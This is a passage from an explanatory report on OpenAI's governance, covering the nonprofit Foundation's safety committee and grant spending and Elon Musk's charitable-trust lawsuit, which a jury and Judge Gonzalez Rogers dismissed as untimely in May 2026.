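The committee seems to have used its powers. Kolter testified at Musk's trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. But its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that the PBC "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization", which is an odd description given that the nonprofit's committee can stop a release.

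The coalition welcomed the Foundation's plans for grants in health, jobs and AI resilience, but not their pace. The Foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion in a year, about 0.5 per cent of a shareholding then worth nearly $200 billion, while a private foundation would have to pay out 5 per cent.

OpenAI also had until late October 2026 to name a second director who would serve only the Foundation. In November OpenAI's page on its structure listed a new director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, but still described the second Foundation-only seat as a future step. Either OpenAI had missed the deadline or it had not updated that part of the page.

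### Musk's claim of a charitable trust

In a lawsuit filed on 5 August 2024, Musk argued that OpenAI should never have built a profit-making company on a charity's work. Two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, reached the jury in May 2026. A third claim was that Microsoft had aided the breach.

A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a charitable purpose and intends that purpose to bind the recipient. Musk had given about $38 million. He said he gave it for a nonprofit that would share its technology, and that his co-founders broke the trust when they made the project closed and commercial. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy answered that nobody had shown any restriction on his gifts or any promise to remain a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

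Musk's strongest evidence about 2019 was testimony from OpenAI's own witness that, after creating the partnership, OpenAI moved all the employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the for-profit side. The Daily Journal reported that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared this to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos. The comparison leaves out that in 2019 the nonprofit still owned the entity that managed the partnership and had a claim on the profits above the caps.

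Before the trial, OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to sue, partly because he had given much of the money through donor-advised funds, which legally own what donors put into them. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, let the case proceed. She reasoned that California courts have allowed people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust to enforce it alongside the attorney general for decades, and that a donor who creates such a trust has that interest. By her reasoning, OpenAI's large donors could have challenged the 2019 structure themselves if they had acted in time.

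Musk sought up to $134 billion, to be paid to the nonprofit rather than to him. He also asked the judge to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and to reverse the 2025 conversion. Reversing the conversion would have undone the move to ordinary shares, and so might have brought back the capped-profit company, which he also opposed.

### Why the date of the partnership mattered

Musk's claims were in time only if he learned of the alleged breach after August 2021, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict* (2026). If the breach was the creation of the partnership, announced in March 2019, the three-year limit for filing expired in the spring of 2022, more than two years before he filed.

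If the founders had taken the charity's assets in 2019, as Musk's lawyers described, his deadline to sue would fall earlier. He therefore argued that the breach was complete only with Microsoft's 2023 investment. He also said that he realised what had happened only in 2022, when he read that OpenAI was worth $20 billion.

Musk's one good answer about the earlier years was that he may have known the company existed without knowing what it had received. Gonzalez Rogers wrote in her January order that no evidence suggested Altman had told him the specific profit caps or told him that almost all of the charity's intellectual property had moved. She twice refused to dismiss the case as too late, and left the jury to decide what he knew and when.

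### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours. Their verdict form had eight questions, the first being whether Musk had filed his charitable trust claim too late. They answered yes. According to Exlitem, a legal news site, the form's instructions were then to answer the same question about his unjust enrichment claim. They answered yes again, which ended their work. Musk's damages expert was testifying before the judge when the clerk interrupted to announce the verdict.

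The jury's role was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers made the decision. She accepted the finding the same day and dismissed both claims "as untimely", Fortune (2026) reported. Microsoft won too, since the claim against it depended on the alleged breach by OpenAI.

William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, said the decision was "not a technical decision, it's a substantive one". It did settle a disputed fact, because the jurors must have believed that Musk knew enough, or should have known enough, by August 2021. Savitt also said they had found that OpenAI is a "not-for-profit, mission-driven organization", but they made no such finding. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether the 2019 partnership broke it. They also did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted unfairly by trying to hire its staff for a rival company, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk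 Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he warned of "a precedent to loot charities". The verdict sets no such precedent, because it did not settle whether the founders' conduct was lawful. An appeal would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and The Decoder (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers said a substantial amount of evidence supported this one.

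No appeal ruling in the charity case had been reported by early December 2026, and the dismissal stood. Musk's AI company, xAI, filed a brief against OpenAI in the Ninth Circuit in August 2026, but in a separate dispute over trade secrets and the hiring of engineers (MLex, *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case*, 2026).
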